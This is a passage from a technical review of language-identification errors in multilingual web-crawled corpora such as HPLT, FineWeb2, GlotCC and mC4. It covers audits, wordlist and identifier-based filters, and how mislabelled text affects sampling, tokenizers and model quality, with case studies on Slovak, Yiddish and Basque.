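HPLT, a European research project, has published inspections of two newer collections. The second release covers 193 languages. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, labelled its text by language with a version of the OpenLID identifier, then read samples in 22 languages that team members spoke. They read 200 documents per language, or 600 for Russian, with longer documents shown as two 500-character excerpts. They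 marked each document that was explicit, unnatural or in the wrong language.

In 19 of the 22 languages, at least 97% of the documents had the right label. The exceptions were Norwegian Nynorsk (93%), Scottish Gaelic (89%) and Asturian (69%), a language of northern Spain. Most of the mislabelled Asturian documents were in Spanish or another language of Spain, and some were lists of search terms such as song titles. Explicit documents made up 2% or less of every sample except the Turkish one, where they made up 6%.

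For the third release, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, had native or fluent speakers inspect 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents in each. They report 95% confidence intervals. Explicit text was below 2% for most languages, and the highest interval was 2–7%, for Norwegian Bokmål. In 18 languages the interval for wrong labels did not go above 4%. These were the other five:

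| Label on the corpus | Documents in another language |
|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% |
| Asturian | 19–31% |
| Croatian | 6–12% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% |
| Serbian | 0–6% |

The "Bosnian" corpus was mostly Serbian because of the missing label described earlier. Before this release, the project had trained the identifier on extra Asturian text. It is unclear whether this helped, because the second release's interval for wrongly labelled Asturian documents, 25–38%, overlaps the interval for this release.

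Judgements about whether a text is unnatural are much less reliable than judgements about which language it is in. One reader of the Czech sample marked 34% of the documents as unnatural, and another marked 1%.

The HPLT results look much better than those from 2021, but we can't tell how much of the difference is real improvement. Kreutzer and colleagues chose the smallest corpora and read single lines. The HPLT teams read whole documents in languages for which they could find readers, and most of these languages have a lot of text online. Yoruba is the only language in the two HPLT inspections that is native to sub-Saharan Africa, the region whose languages had the worst corpora in 2021. Burchell and colleagues had also discarded documents shorter than 500 characters, which are harder to label correctly, before the inspection. They had used a blocklist of adult sites too, which would have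 lowered the share of explicit text.

A correctly labelled corpus can also lack variety. In the second HPLT release, religious sites supplied 99% of the documents in Dyula, 96% in Fon and 95% in Bemba, all African languages. Religious organisations publish in many languages that have little else online, but language identifiers trained mostly on scripture may also miss other kinds of pages.

### Auditing one language in depth

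Auditors who cover hundreds of corpora can spend only an hour or two on each, so researchers who know a particular language have started to audit its corpora separately. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, examine corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and Switzerland, and review earlier findings. Kreutzer and colleagues judged only about 12% of the Lombard-English pairs in WikiMatrix to be usable. A later study by Ramponi found that 12.8% of the Lombard text across CCAligned, OSCAR and WikiMatrix was correct. These figures can't be read as rates of correct language labeling, because Kreutzer and colleagues coded 81% of the pairs in the WikiMatrix sample as mistranslations and only 5% as wrong language.

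Reading by hand is slow, and developers release new crawls all the time. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tried giving part of the work to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools over many steps. They chose the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. Slovak has about five million speakers and is closely related to Czech, a larger language. FineWeb2's developers use a word-list filter against related languages only where they estimate contamination above 10%, so they don't apply it to Slovak.

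The agent could run counts over the whole corpus but read at most 300 documents per run. The team told it to look for systematic defects, without naming any or mentioning Czech. For each defect, it had to write a database rule that selects the affected documents, for example by matching addresses that end in ".web.app". Each of the three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84. A native speaker then labelled documents from each finding, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or if it was junk.

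| What the agent reported | Share of the corpus | Defective documents, by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated content farm | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, jumbled words | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam, stuffed with keywords | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam, aggregator pages | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Machine-translated health articles | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
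| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 2 of 25 |

The human labels support six of the seven findings. The exception is the finding about health articles, which were no worse than random documents. The three adult spam findings are overlapping versions of one phenomenon, and so are the two Czech findings.

By this measure, Czech is a minor problem in the Slovak corpus. Both Czech findings come from a rule that selects documents that three other identifiers all label as Czech. The rule matches 0.17% of the corpus, but some of those documents are actually Slovak, because all three identifiers mislabel informal Slovak typed without accents. The true share could also be higher, because the rule misses any Czech document that one of the three labels as Slovak. Bosnian, like Slovak, has close relatives with far more text online, but its corpus is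 mostly in another language. FineWeb2's identifier has labels for both Czech and Slovak, which is probably one reason for the difference.

The larger defects had little to do with wrong labels. The content farm is 1.4 million pages of stitched-together text, much of it about money, on free Google hosting. It makes up 12.3% of the words in the corpus. FineWeb2's identifier gave these pages an average score of 0.98 for Slovak, and none had enough near-duplicates to look suspicious. The adult spam often scored above 0.99. Language identification could not have removed these pages, because most of their words are Slovak.

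The agent was not clearly better than a simpler method. Šuppa and colleagues showed the same model the 300 documents with the lowest language scores and asked it to find defects. This cost $1.03 and produced four rules that the human labels supported, compared with two or three from each run of the agent. Only the agent provided exact counts for the whole corpus. Its seven rules can be rerun in under a second, so developers could check every new crawl for the same defects. But only one person labelled the documents, and FineWeb2 includes much smaller languages than Slovak.

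### Lost pages and missing readers

All of these audits measure precision but not recall, because their readers see only the pages that carry a given language's label, and not pages in that language that were given another label. In HPLT 3.0, at most 6% of the documents in the Serbian corpus are in another language, but someone reading that corpus could not tell that many Serbian pages in Latin script were missing from it. Those pages were discovered only because other people were reading the Bosnian corpus. mC4 had no Kinyarwanda corpus to audit, and its Kinyarwanda pages were discovered only when a volunteer read the corpus labeled "Shona".

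Measuring recall for a language would mean searching for it in all the other corpora. If one in every 100,000 pages labelled as Italian were really in Lombard, a reader would have to check about 100,000 pages to find one. Web addresses offer a clue that is easier to check. In the second HPLT release, 29% of the documents labelled as Bosnian came from sites with Serbia's ".rs" ending and 13% from sites with Bosnia's ".ba". Burchell and colleagues found that this clue works best in Europe. Many corpora in African languages come mostly from addresses such as ".com" and ".org", which are not tied to a country.

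Audits also have too few people who can read the languages. The HPLT teams inspected 22 of 193 languages in one release and 23 of nearly 200 in the next, and FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand. The languages nobody on a team can read are also likely to have the least text for training an identifier, so results from the inspected languages probably overstate how accurate the labels are overall. Non-speakers can recognise computer code, garbled characters or the wrong script, but they have much more trouble telling a language from its close relatives. The volunteers in 2021 also had no category for text that was almost right but in the wrong dialect.

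Judging whole documents can also hide text in a second language. Oepen and colleagues automatically checked the language of each segment (roughly, each line) within the documents. On average, only 71.5% of the segments matched the language of the document. Some of the mismatches will be the checker's errors on short segments, but a document that a reader counts as Asturian may still contain a good deal of Spanish.

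Small samples also often miss rare material. If a reader finds no explicit text in 100 random documents, the true share could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The Slovak corpus contains about 100,000 documents of adult spam, but these are only 0.39% of the total, so a random sample of 200 documents would have a 46% chance of containing none. A sample of that size is enough to show that a "Bosnian" corpus is mostly Serbian, but not that a corpus is free of harmful pages.

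## Which filters correct the labels, and what do they cost?

Most methods that developers use against wrong labels recheck each labelled text and delete it if it fails, rather than correcting the label. Deleting English essays from an Oromo corpus makes the corpus cleaner, but any Oromo pages filed under other languages stay misfiled, and only a better identifier can recover them. Filters and better identifiers both risk losing some of the little real text that a small language has.

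### Checking whole words

Character n-grams caused many of the errors in the 2020 crawl, so Caswell and colleagues filtered by whole words. For example, "essay" contains a letter sequence common in Oromo but is not an Oromo word.

The simplest filter deletes any sentence in which fewer than 20% of the words are on a list of known words for the language. The lists have a median length of about 15,000 words. This works against garbled text and unrelated languages, but not against close relatives. For example, it fails to remove English from a Nigerian Pidgin corpus because most words in an English sentence are also words in Nigerian Pidgin.

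For close relatives, the team built a filter that looks for marker words. "Wetin", meaning "what", is common in Pidgin and does not occur in English, so a single "wetin" is enough to keep a sentence. To find such words, the team gave each word t in a language L a score:

score(t, L) = frequency of t in L × rarity of t across languages ÷ frequency of t on the web

The rarity term falls as the word appears in the training text of more languages. It counts English and K'iche', a Mayan language, equally, although text wrongly labelled as Pidgin is far more likely to be English. Dividing by the word's frequency on the web, which the team estimated from seven million random sentences, corrects for this. The filter then uses just enough of the top-scoring words to recognise a chosen share of clean test sentences, which was 90% in the main trial. A longer list would lose fewer correctly labelled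 sentences but let more mislabelled ones through.

The team also trained an identifier based on the Transformer. It learned from labelled sentences and, at the same time, from the noisy crawl through a task that needs no labels. On clean test sentences, its false positive rate was 44% lower than the older n-gram identifier's.

The transformer alone raised median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%, though the paper's abstract reports this gain in a sentence that introduces both the wordlists and the transformer. The known-words filter alone reached 52.5%, and the marker-word filter alone reached 47.5%. The paper gives no precision figure for a combination.

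These medians also depend on a single language. The full results cover 17 languages, but the published medians match them only if Cherokee is left out. With all 17, the medians are 6% before filtering, 59% with known words, 49% with marker words and 60.3% with the transformer, so the transformer's lead over the simplest filter almost disappears. The best method varied greatly by language:

| Corpus | Unfiltered | Known words | Marker words | Transformer |
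|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Zhuang | 1% | 59% | 3% | 15% |
| Bhojpuri | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Ahirani | 49% | 38% | 46% | 96% |
| Swiss German | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The transformer did best on Bhojpuri and Ahirani, two Indian languages that share many words with Hindi. It did badly on Cherokee because it kept English sentences written in Cherokee characters, which a wordlist easily rejects. No filter worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole. It resembles both Portuguese, which is far more common online, and Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole for which the identifier had no label.

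The filters seem to discard few correct sentences from clean test data, where median recall was 98.5% for known words, 92% for marker words and 98.7% for the transformer. Losses appear much larger for some languages in crawled text. The transformer kept 98.6% of the clean Ahirani sentences but deleted 86.6% of the crawled "Ahirani" corpus. Before filtering, about 49% of that corpus was correctly labeled. Afterward, 96.4% of the remaining 13.4% was correct, or about 13% of the original corpus. By this estimate, the transformer deleted nearly three quarters of the real Ahirani sentences. The estimate is rough because the samples had only about 100 sentences, but sampling error could not plausibly explain so large a gap. For Twi, the same calculation shows almost no loss.

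Caswell and colleagues also ran the known-words filter on the smallest corpora in OSCAR. All 60 sentences in the Nahuatl corpus were correct, but the filter passed only 30% of them. It passed 69% of the "Wu Chinese" corpus, in which no sentence was correct. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, the filter checks individual characters instead, and related languages use the same ones.

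For their final dataset, the team applied the known-words filter with longer lists and then the transformer. In the 500 smaller languages, the transformer cut the median corpus from 970,000 sentences to 100,000.

### FineWeb2's contamination scores

Penedo and colleagues also use marker words, but choose them with a simpler formula:

affinity(t, L) = count of t in L ÷ count of t in all languages

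Each language's word list is based on word counts in GlotLID's training text. A word is listed if its affinity, the share of its occurrences that are in that language, is above 0.85. For example, if "wetin" appears 950 times in the Pidgin text and 50 times in all the other languages together, its affinity is 0.95 and it goes on the Pidgin list. If "match" appears 300 times in Pidgin and 60,000 times elsewhere, its affinity is about 0.005 and it stays off.

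Because the formula uses raw counts, a small language compared with a large one can have very few marker words. For example, a word that makes up one in 100 words of Pidgin and one in a million words of English is an excellent marker. But if there are 100,000 words of Pidgin text and a billion of English, the word appears 1,000 times in each, and its affinity is only 0.5.

The contamination score for a corpus is the share of its documents that contain no marker word. Penedo and colleagues calculated it from 10,000 random documents per language, and about a third of 1,900 languages scored above 10%. They report that text from a related large language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. In languages that scored above 10%, they deleted documents without a marker word unless the web address suggested that the label was right.

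One of their examples is a BBC sports page in Nigerian Pidgin. GlotLID labels the page as Pidgin, and it passes the quality filters. The wordlist filter then marks it for deletion because it contains none of the marker words on the short Pidgin list. A final rule searches the page's address for seven terms, including "pidgin", "naija", ".ng" and the language code "pcm". The address contains "pidgin", so the page stays. An English page mislabeled as Pidgin would normally be deleted, but one from a Nigerian newspaper with a ".ng" address would stay because the rule checks only the address.

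To test the filter, native speakers labelled 2,000 random documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Real documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

For Bavarian, the filter removed most of the contamination and lost very little Bavarian text. For Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, the percentages correspond to 42 documents actually in Gilaki among the 2,000. The filter kept 40 of them and removed about 95% of the documents in other languages, but 107 of those remained, so most of the corpus was still not in Gilaki.

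In the Moroccan Arabic sample, the filter deleted about 63% of the documents, although 98% of the sample was in the wrong language. It kept 31 of the 35 documents that were in Moroccan Arabic, along with 718 that were not. A contamination score can therefore be much too low, just as it can be too high for Pidgin. Penedo and colleagues blame GlotLID's training text, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly and supplied the marker words. The filter could require several marker words per document, but that would need tuning for each language and might remove more real text.

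Wordlists can also contain words from the languages they are supposed to filter out. FineWeb2 requires every document to contain at least two very common words of its language. These words come from the language's Wikipedia or, if it has none, from GlotLID's training text. The Dagbani corpus was still two terabytes, implausibly large for a language with about a million native speakers, and most of it was English and German. Dagbani Wikipedia contains English articles that editors have copied for later translation, so English words had got onto the list. The team removed the reference sections and any articles that GlotLID identified as English with more than 70% confidence, then rebuilt the list. The new list removed over 99% of the text labelled Dagbani.

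### Letting the identifier reject a text

An identifier could reject such text itself if it had a label for it. Without one, it has to label the text as a real language, and fastText's way of storing n-grams makes the problem worse. To save memory, fastText assigns n-grams to a fixed number of slots, a million in GlotLID, each with one vector. An n-gram that never appeared in training still gets a slot, whose vector was learned from other n-grams. Text in an unfamiliar script can therefore receive a confident label for an unrelated language.

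Kargaran and colleagues added 157 "undetermined" labels to GlotLID for scripts without reliable training text, such as New Tai Lue. They trained each label on 100,000 lines of random characters from its script. They generated some examples for the noise labels by opening image files as text or putting spaces between letters, and found others by searching Google for typical fragments of badly converted PDFs.

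The GlotCC pipeline labels text with GlotLID and then runs further checks on each document. It deletes a document if at least 10% of its characters are in a script that the labelled language does not use, or if at least 60% of its lines receive a different label from the document as a whole. Other rules remove lists, repeated words and pages containing curly brackets, which usually indicate computer code.

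An audit of 653 of the resulting corpora found that an average of 93% of the text was in the right language, with a median of 100%. This audit was easier to pass than those of older corpora, which had far worse results. The auditors usually did not speak the languages, so they relied on web addresses, page code and searches for similar text, and they left out languages they could not determine. They read at most 20 pages per language. Even if all 20 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

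The audit also found ten languages for which GlotLID has no label. The undetermined labels cover only unfamiliar scripts, so they do not help with such a language if it uses a familiar script.

### Training an identifier to ignore the subject

Filters cannot make up for an identifier that has learned a language only from scripture. *ConLID* changes the training instead. Like fastText, this identifier turns each text into a vector and learns to predict the right label from it. It is also trained with a contrastive objective, which aims to give texts in the same language similar vectors and texts in different languages dissimilar ones. A Yoruba Bible verse and a Yoruba chat message should therefore have similar vectors.

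For each text i, let A be the sum of exp(z(i)·z(p) ÷ τ) over the other texts p in the same language, and let B be the same sum over texts in different languages. The constant τ, set at 0.05, controls how much the most similar texts dominate the sums. The extra penalty for text i is:

penalty(i) = −log(A ÷ (A + B))

If A is 3 and B is 1, the penalty is 0.29. If B is 9 because texts in other languages are more similar to text i, the penalty rises to 1.39. Training adds the average penalty to the usual penalty for wrong labels and adjusts the vectors to reduce the total.

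The identifier trains on batches of 128 texts but has 2,099 labels, so a text would rarely share a batch with another in the same language. The team therefore stored the previous 2,048 texts and compared each new text with those too. Without the stored texts, the contrastive objective made almost no difference.

*ConLID* compares the new identifier with one trained on the same data without the contrastive objective. On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, both had an F1 of about 98.6%. The gains appeared on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

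| Languages in the test | F1 with ordinary training | F1 with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| 30 with under 10,000 training sentences | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| 95 with only Bible text in training | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| 7 with only chat, web and translation data in training | 81.6% | 87.0% |

Languages with only Bible text gained less than those with more varied text, although only seven languages had more varied text. In another experiment, the team trained both kinds of identifier on Bible text alone and tested them on other kinds of text, where the contrastive objective changed F1 by between −1.0 and +2.5 points. An identifier that has never seen chat cannot easily learn what chat and scripture have in common.

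The new identifier still confuses closely related languages. It made 183 errors on Karelian, all of them labelling the text as Livvi, a close relative. It gave texts in Chimborazo Highland Quichua, spoken in Ecuador, 15 different wrong labels, but 60% of the errors were labels for one related language, Southern Pastaza Quechua. Some errors are only differences in naming. Nearly all the mislabelled Croatian texts received a broader Serbo-Croatian label that includes Croatian.

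The team also relabelled documents from FineWeb2. ConLID and GlotLID agreed on 91% of the documents in languages with more training text, but on only 59% in 273 languages with less. *ConLID* suggests that the ConLID model's labels are probably right where the two disagree, because that model did better on the human rights translations. But nobody read the disputed documents, and a lead of about three points on one formal text is weak evidence of which model is right in the other 41%.

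### Requiring two identifiers to agree

If two identifiers make different mistakes, a developer can keep only the texts on which they agree. *OpenLID-v3* tests this idea with GlotLID and a new version of OpenLID, also called OpenLID-v3. The new version adds Serbian in Latin letters and a "not a language" label, which fills two of the gaps that had led to contamination in HPLT 3.0. The combination accepts a label only if both identifiers rank it first and OpenLID-v3 gives it a score of at least 0.5.

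The team tried the combination on FLORES+, the human rights translations and FastSpell, a set of web texts in closely related languages:

| Test | False positives per 100,000: GlotLID alone / both agree | Recall: GlotLID alone / both agree |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 3.8 / 2.6 | 98.1% / 96.5% |
| Human rights translations | 8.7 / 4.5 | 96.9% / 94.6% |
| FastSpell | 350 / 150 | 91.0% / 87.8% |

Requiring the two identifiers to agree cut false positives by a third to more than a half and lowered recall by two or three points. But this is not enough for a very rare language. If a crawl of a billion pages contained 10,000 in that language, the FLORES+ rates would give a precision of about 20% for GlotLID alone and 27% when both identifiers had to agree.

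Average precision rose from 94.6% to 97.1% on FastSpell but fell from 99.5% to 98.3% on FLORES+. Languages on which the two identifiers rarely or never agree probably pulled the FLORES+ average down.

The losses are also uneven. In a test of three regional languages of Italy, the combination removed 45% of the Venetian samples but hardly any of the Ligurian or Friulian ones. In another test, on posts by 123 Twitter users who wrote in Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin or Serbian, the two identifiers disagreed on every user, so a corpus built this way would have contained none of their posts. On parliamentary debates, precision for Bosnian rose only from 9.6% to 13.2%, while recall fell from 43.8% to 34.6%.

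The team also tried adding specialist identifiers that each distinguish languages within one related group, such as the Scandinavian languages, but these made no significant difference on FLORES+ or the human rights translations. *OpenLID-v3* concludes that more and better labelled text would be more effective. The HPLT project chose the combination with GlotLID for its fourth release, so these losses probably affect a corpus that developers can now train on.

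### What the filters throw away

Informal writing is especially at risk. *OpenLID-v3* examined 50 Croatian sentences from parliamentary debates that the combination had not recognised as Croatian, Bosnian or Serbian. Of these, 64% had non-standard syntax, usually because a speaker had rambled in colloquial language. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that GlotCC's check on individual lines similarly leaves their corpus with fewer pages that mix languages.

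Wordlists may favour religious pages. For 1,254 of the 2,099 labels in ConLID's version of the GlotLID training data, all the text comes from the Bible. FineWeb2 takes its marker words from the GlotLID corpus, so for many languages they are the vocabulary of a Bible translation, and a page about football may not contain any of them. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's corpora, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In GlotCC, religious sites supply 44% of the documents in languages with 10 to 99 documents, but less than 0.1% in languages with more than 10,000. The filters cannot fully explain this skew, since many small languages have little else online. Separating the two causes would require reading the pages that the filters deleted.

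The filters differ widely in how much computation they need. Looking up words in a list is fast, even for a huge corpus. Kargaran and colleagues estimate that GlotLID needs about 340 hours to label one Common Crawl snapshot with 48 parallel processes. Nearly four fifths of that time goes on labelling every line as well as every document. At that rate, a hundred snapshots would take almost four years on the same hardware. ConLID needed eight powerful graphics processors for training, but its simple design avoids running a transformer over a whole crawl. Caswell and colleagues reduced the computation by using their transformer only on text that had already passed less demanding filters.

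Four of the five studies measured only the accuracy of the labels. Kargaran and colleagues say they did not train a language model because most minority languages have no tests for evaluating one. Penedo and colleagues trained models, each on a single language, and scored them on reading, knowledge and reasoning tasks. Text selected by GlotLID produced better models than text selected by fastText's 176-language identifier in the larger languages, but slightly worse models in the smaller ones.

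Penedo and colleagues also trained models to choose the cut-offs. In Swahili, the average score on the tasks was 8.8% with no cut-off and 10.9% with a cut-off of 0.3. The paper's text describes a cut-off of around 0.3 as the best, but its table shows a higher score, 11.6%, for a cut-off of 0.54, which removed 70% of the documents. Differences of this size may be partly chance, because two very mild cut-offs gave scores a full point apart. They did not run a comparable trial of the wordlist filter, so its effect on a trained model is unknown.

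## How does a wrong label change what a model learns?

In ordinary pretraining, a language model never sees the language label. It reads a run of tokens and predicts the next one, and training reduces a number called the loss:

loss = the average of −log P(next token | the tokens before it)

The label isn't in this formula, so a Spanish page labeled as Asturian still teaches the model Spanish. If a developer trained on every page of a crawl exactly once, with no filtering, wrong labels would not affect what the model learns.

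Developers use language labels to decide which pages to drop and how often to repeat the rest. They also count labelled pages to judge how well a model should know a language. Wrong labels can distort all of these decisions.

Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, had much less Welsh training data than its labels indicated. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports 9,000 hours of audio labeled as Welsh for translation into English, more than for French, Spanish or Russian, but most of it was English speech with English captions. Whisper's developers also used the language label to choose the task, so these recordings became translation examples when they should have been transcription examples. Whisper scored only 13 on Welsh translation in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. Across languages, the amount of training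 data explained 83% of the variation in transcription accuracy (on logarithmic scales) but only 24% of the variation in translation scores. The team suspects that misidentified audio is part of the reason for the weaker relationship in translation.

### Boosting small languages

Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, count 9.7 trillion characters of English in mC4, over 92,000 times as many as of Yoruba. A model that sampled text in those proportions would hardly ever meet Yoruba, so developers give small languages a boost. *mT5* (2020), the report on the model for which Google built mC4, uses this rule, where n(L) is the number of documents labelled as language L:

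share of draws for L = n(L)^a ÷ the sum of n(K)^a over every language K

If a is 1, languages keep their natural proportions, and if a is 0, they all get the same share. The mT5 team chose 0.3 as a compromise between large and small languages. At that setting, a corpus 92,000 times as large as another gets only about 31 times as many draws.

The rule counts labels, so it also boosts text that has the wrong one. Suppose a crawl has two corpora, a large one of a billion documents and a small one of 100,000, of which only 10,000 are really in the small language. With a at 0.3, the large corpus has a weight of 501. The table compares the small corpus as it stands with a clean version containing only the 10,000 genuine documents:

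| | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the small corpus | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight, n^0.3 | 31.6 | 15.8 |
| Share of draws for the label | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Share of draws for genuine text | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Times each genuine document comes up in ten million draws | 6 | 31 |

Cleaning the corpus halves the label's share but gives the genuine text about five times as many draws. If a fraction g of a small corpus is genuine, cleaning it multiplies the draws of genuine text by roughly g^(a − 1). When a is 1, the factor is 1, so contamination doesn't reduce the draws of genuine text. The factor rises as a falls, and would reach ten in this example if a were 0. Contamination therefore displaces the most genuine text when a developer boosts small languages most.

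A wrong label also changes how often a page is sampled during training. In the contaminated crawl, each document in the small corpus is sampled about 630 times as often as each document in the large one. English junk under the small corpus's label gets that boost, while a genuine page misfiled in the large corpus loses it and may never be sampled, even though it is still in the training data. The second kind of error is common. *ConLID* reports that most misclassifications put a text under a language with more resources.

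The exponent of 0.3 comes from models of 2019 and 2020, and developers of newer models may mix languages differently.

### More genuine text or more repetition?

Drawing from the clean corpus five times as often brings less than five times the benefit, because the model is trained on the same documents again. Chung and colleagues calculate that with mT5's exponent and a budget of a trillion tokens, a model repeats the smallest mC4 corpora more than 100 times. They trained models of three sizes and tested them on Yoruba text held back from training. The largest model's loss on this text showed clear overfitting, meaning that it was memorising its training text at the expense of handling new text. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting at first, but did in a longer run, after about 300,000 steps.

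Too little boosting also hurt. When languages kept their natural proportions in the training data, the loss for Yoruba stayed far above the loss for English, and a bigger model did little to close the gap.

Chung and colleagues' own method, UniMax, gives every language an equal share of training but caps how many times a model may repeat any corpus. It did better than the mT5 rule on a Swahili question-answering test, with fewer Swahili examples. Under UniMax, the effect of contamination depends on whether a corpus reaches the cap. If a small corpus reaches it, the model trains on each genuine document the same number of times whether or not the corpus is clean, and the contamination only takes training examples away from other languages. A larger corpus that stays under the cap has a fixed share, so if half of it is in the wrong language, like the Marathi sample from mC4, the genuine text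 supplies half as many training examples as it would if the corpus were clean.

Chung and colleagues first raised mC4's confidence cut-off from 0.7 to 0.95 because wrong labels would have distorted their comparison. This removed 6.1% of all documents, but 86% of those labelled Welsh, 85% of those labelled Sindhi and 84% of those labelled Luxembourgish. They checked several hundred examples and found clearly fewer wrong labels, but they don't report how many genuine Welsh pages they lost. Under mT5's sampling rule, a corpus that shrinks by 86% is still sampled about 55% as often as before, so each remaining page appears about four times as often. That repetition is worth accepting if the deleted pages were mostly English, but if they were mostly Welsh, the model trains on repeated pages in place of more varied Welsh text.

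Penedo and colleagues tested a different way of choosing how often to repeat each page. They recorded how many copies each page had when they removed near-duplicates, then repeated pages up to ten times, depending on how often the quality filters rejected pages with a similar number of copies. In a mostly mislabelled corpus, these rejection rates would largely reflect pages in some other language.

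Wrong labels also affect the model's vocabulary. Before pretraining, developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The mT5 team built theirs from text sampled at the same rates as the training data. In the example above, genuine text would make up 0.6% of the tokenizer's sample instead of a possible 3.1%, so fewer of the language's words would get their own tokens, and the model would need more tokens to read the same sentence. Such differences between languages can be large, whatever the cause. Based on corpus statistics in *MAMELOSHNLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, uses an average of nearly six tokens for a Yiddish word and about 1.3 for an English word.

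### Yiddish: cleaner text and better models

Katz and colleagues examined all 143,708 pages that mC4 labels as Yiddish:

| What the pages contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Yiddish from known native sources | 42.2% |
| Suspected machine translation | 29.8% |
| Hebrew | 21.9% |
| Short fragments, mixed pages and small unlisted sources | 6.2% |

Yiddish and Hebrew share a script, so the team trained a classifier just to tell them apart. Its labels matched the language code in the web address on 99.6% of the 50,030 pages that had such a code. To find machine translation, the team looked for sites that offer the same content in many languages. A sample of 50 suspected sites had an average of 25 language versions, many of them gambling, gaming or pornographic pages that a Yiddish-speaking community is unlikely to have produced.

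Only the Hebrew text is clearly mislabelled. The machine-translated pages are in a kind of Yiddish, and even a perfect language identifier might keep them, but a model trained on them learns a different Yiddish from the one native writers use. Everyday words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the content words on pages from native sources and 3.6% on the suspected translations.

The team then built a cleaner corpus of 915 million words, mostly from 12,000 digitised books, and continued training Llama 3.1 on it, with some English mixed in. The resulting model, MameLoshnLM, averaged 62.6 over 14 tests, compared with 56.8 for the original Llama and 57.0 for Gemma 2, the best of the other models. It scored 75.3 on translation from English into Yiddish, compared with 59.6 for Llama. Hebrew-origin words made up 4.7% of the content words in its translations, compared with 1.6% in Llama's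 and 6.2% in human translations of the same sentences. It found the dictionary form of past participles, which are often irregular in Yiddish, 50.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for Llama.

This doesn't show that cleaning the data caused the improvement. Nobody trained a comparison model on mC4's Yiddish, and the new corpus is about three times as large, even counting the Hebrew and machine-translated text in mC4's. MameLoshnLM was also probably trained on far more Yiddish than a general model. Katz and colleagues suggest that Llama uses few Hebrew-origin words because it was trained on machine-translated text. This is plausible, but they could not inspect Llama's training data, and Llama used these words even less often than the machine-translated pages do.

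A second experiment in the study, closer to a test of contamination, kept the same Yiddish corpus but varied the other training text. One version replaced some of the English with Hebrew and German, and another added Hebrew, German, Russian and Polish. Misfiled Hebrew might be fairly harmless if text from related languages helped a model with Yiddish. Both resulting models did well on translation and improved a few scores, but neither was consistently better. On several tasks that depend on knowledge of Yiddish, they did worse than MameLoshnLM and even the original Llama. The lower scores did not come from training on less Yiddish, because the amount stayed the same.

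### When a cleaner corpus made little difference

An older experiment on Basque found almost no benefit from cleaner text. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022), in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, collected text from 33 well-edited Basque websites and named the result EusCrawl. Native speakers read 100 documents from it, mixed with 100 each from mC4 and CC-100, without knowing which was which. The team then trained one model of the same design on each corpus, plus one on Basque Wikipedia, and averaged the scores on five language-understanding tasks:

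| Training corpus | Tokens | Documents rated high quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| CC-100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

Most of the gap between the first three models comes from one task, judging the stance of tweets about vaccines. Scores on that task varied by several points between repeat runs, and without it the three averages are within half a point of each other. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the amount and variety of text matter more than its quality. EusCrawl is mostly news, and the two crawled corpora probably had more text that resembled tweets.

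The Wikipedia result may also reflect repetition. All four models trained for the same number of steps. If every sequence was full length, that means about 310 passes through EusCrawl and nearly 2,000 through Wikipedia.

The result may not hold for a corpus like Oromo or Bosnian. Basque has no close living relative, so an identifier is less likely to fill its corpus with a neighbouring language. The readers found a significant number of documents in mC4 that weren't in Basque, but most of the problems in both crawled corpora were incoherent, noisy or empty text. Artetxe and colleagues also point out that they did not test how well the models write. A model trained on poor Basque might classify a tweet correctly and still write badly. The Yiddish results suggest that this can happen, because general models translated respectably out of Yiddish but much worse into it.

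### Random noise

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of contamination by training models on English web text mixed with random tokens. The models were the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

They explain this with a mixture model. If a share α of the training text is noise, the model learns from the distribution

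P(mixed) = α × P(noise) + (1 − α) × P(clean)

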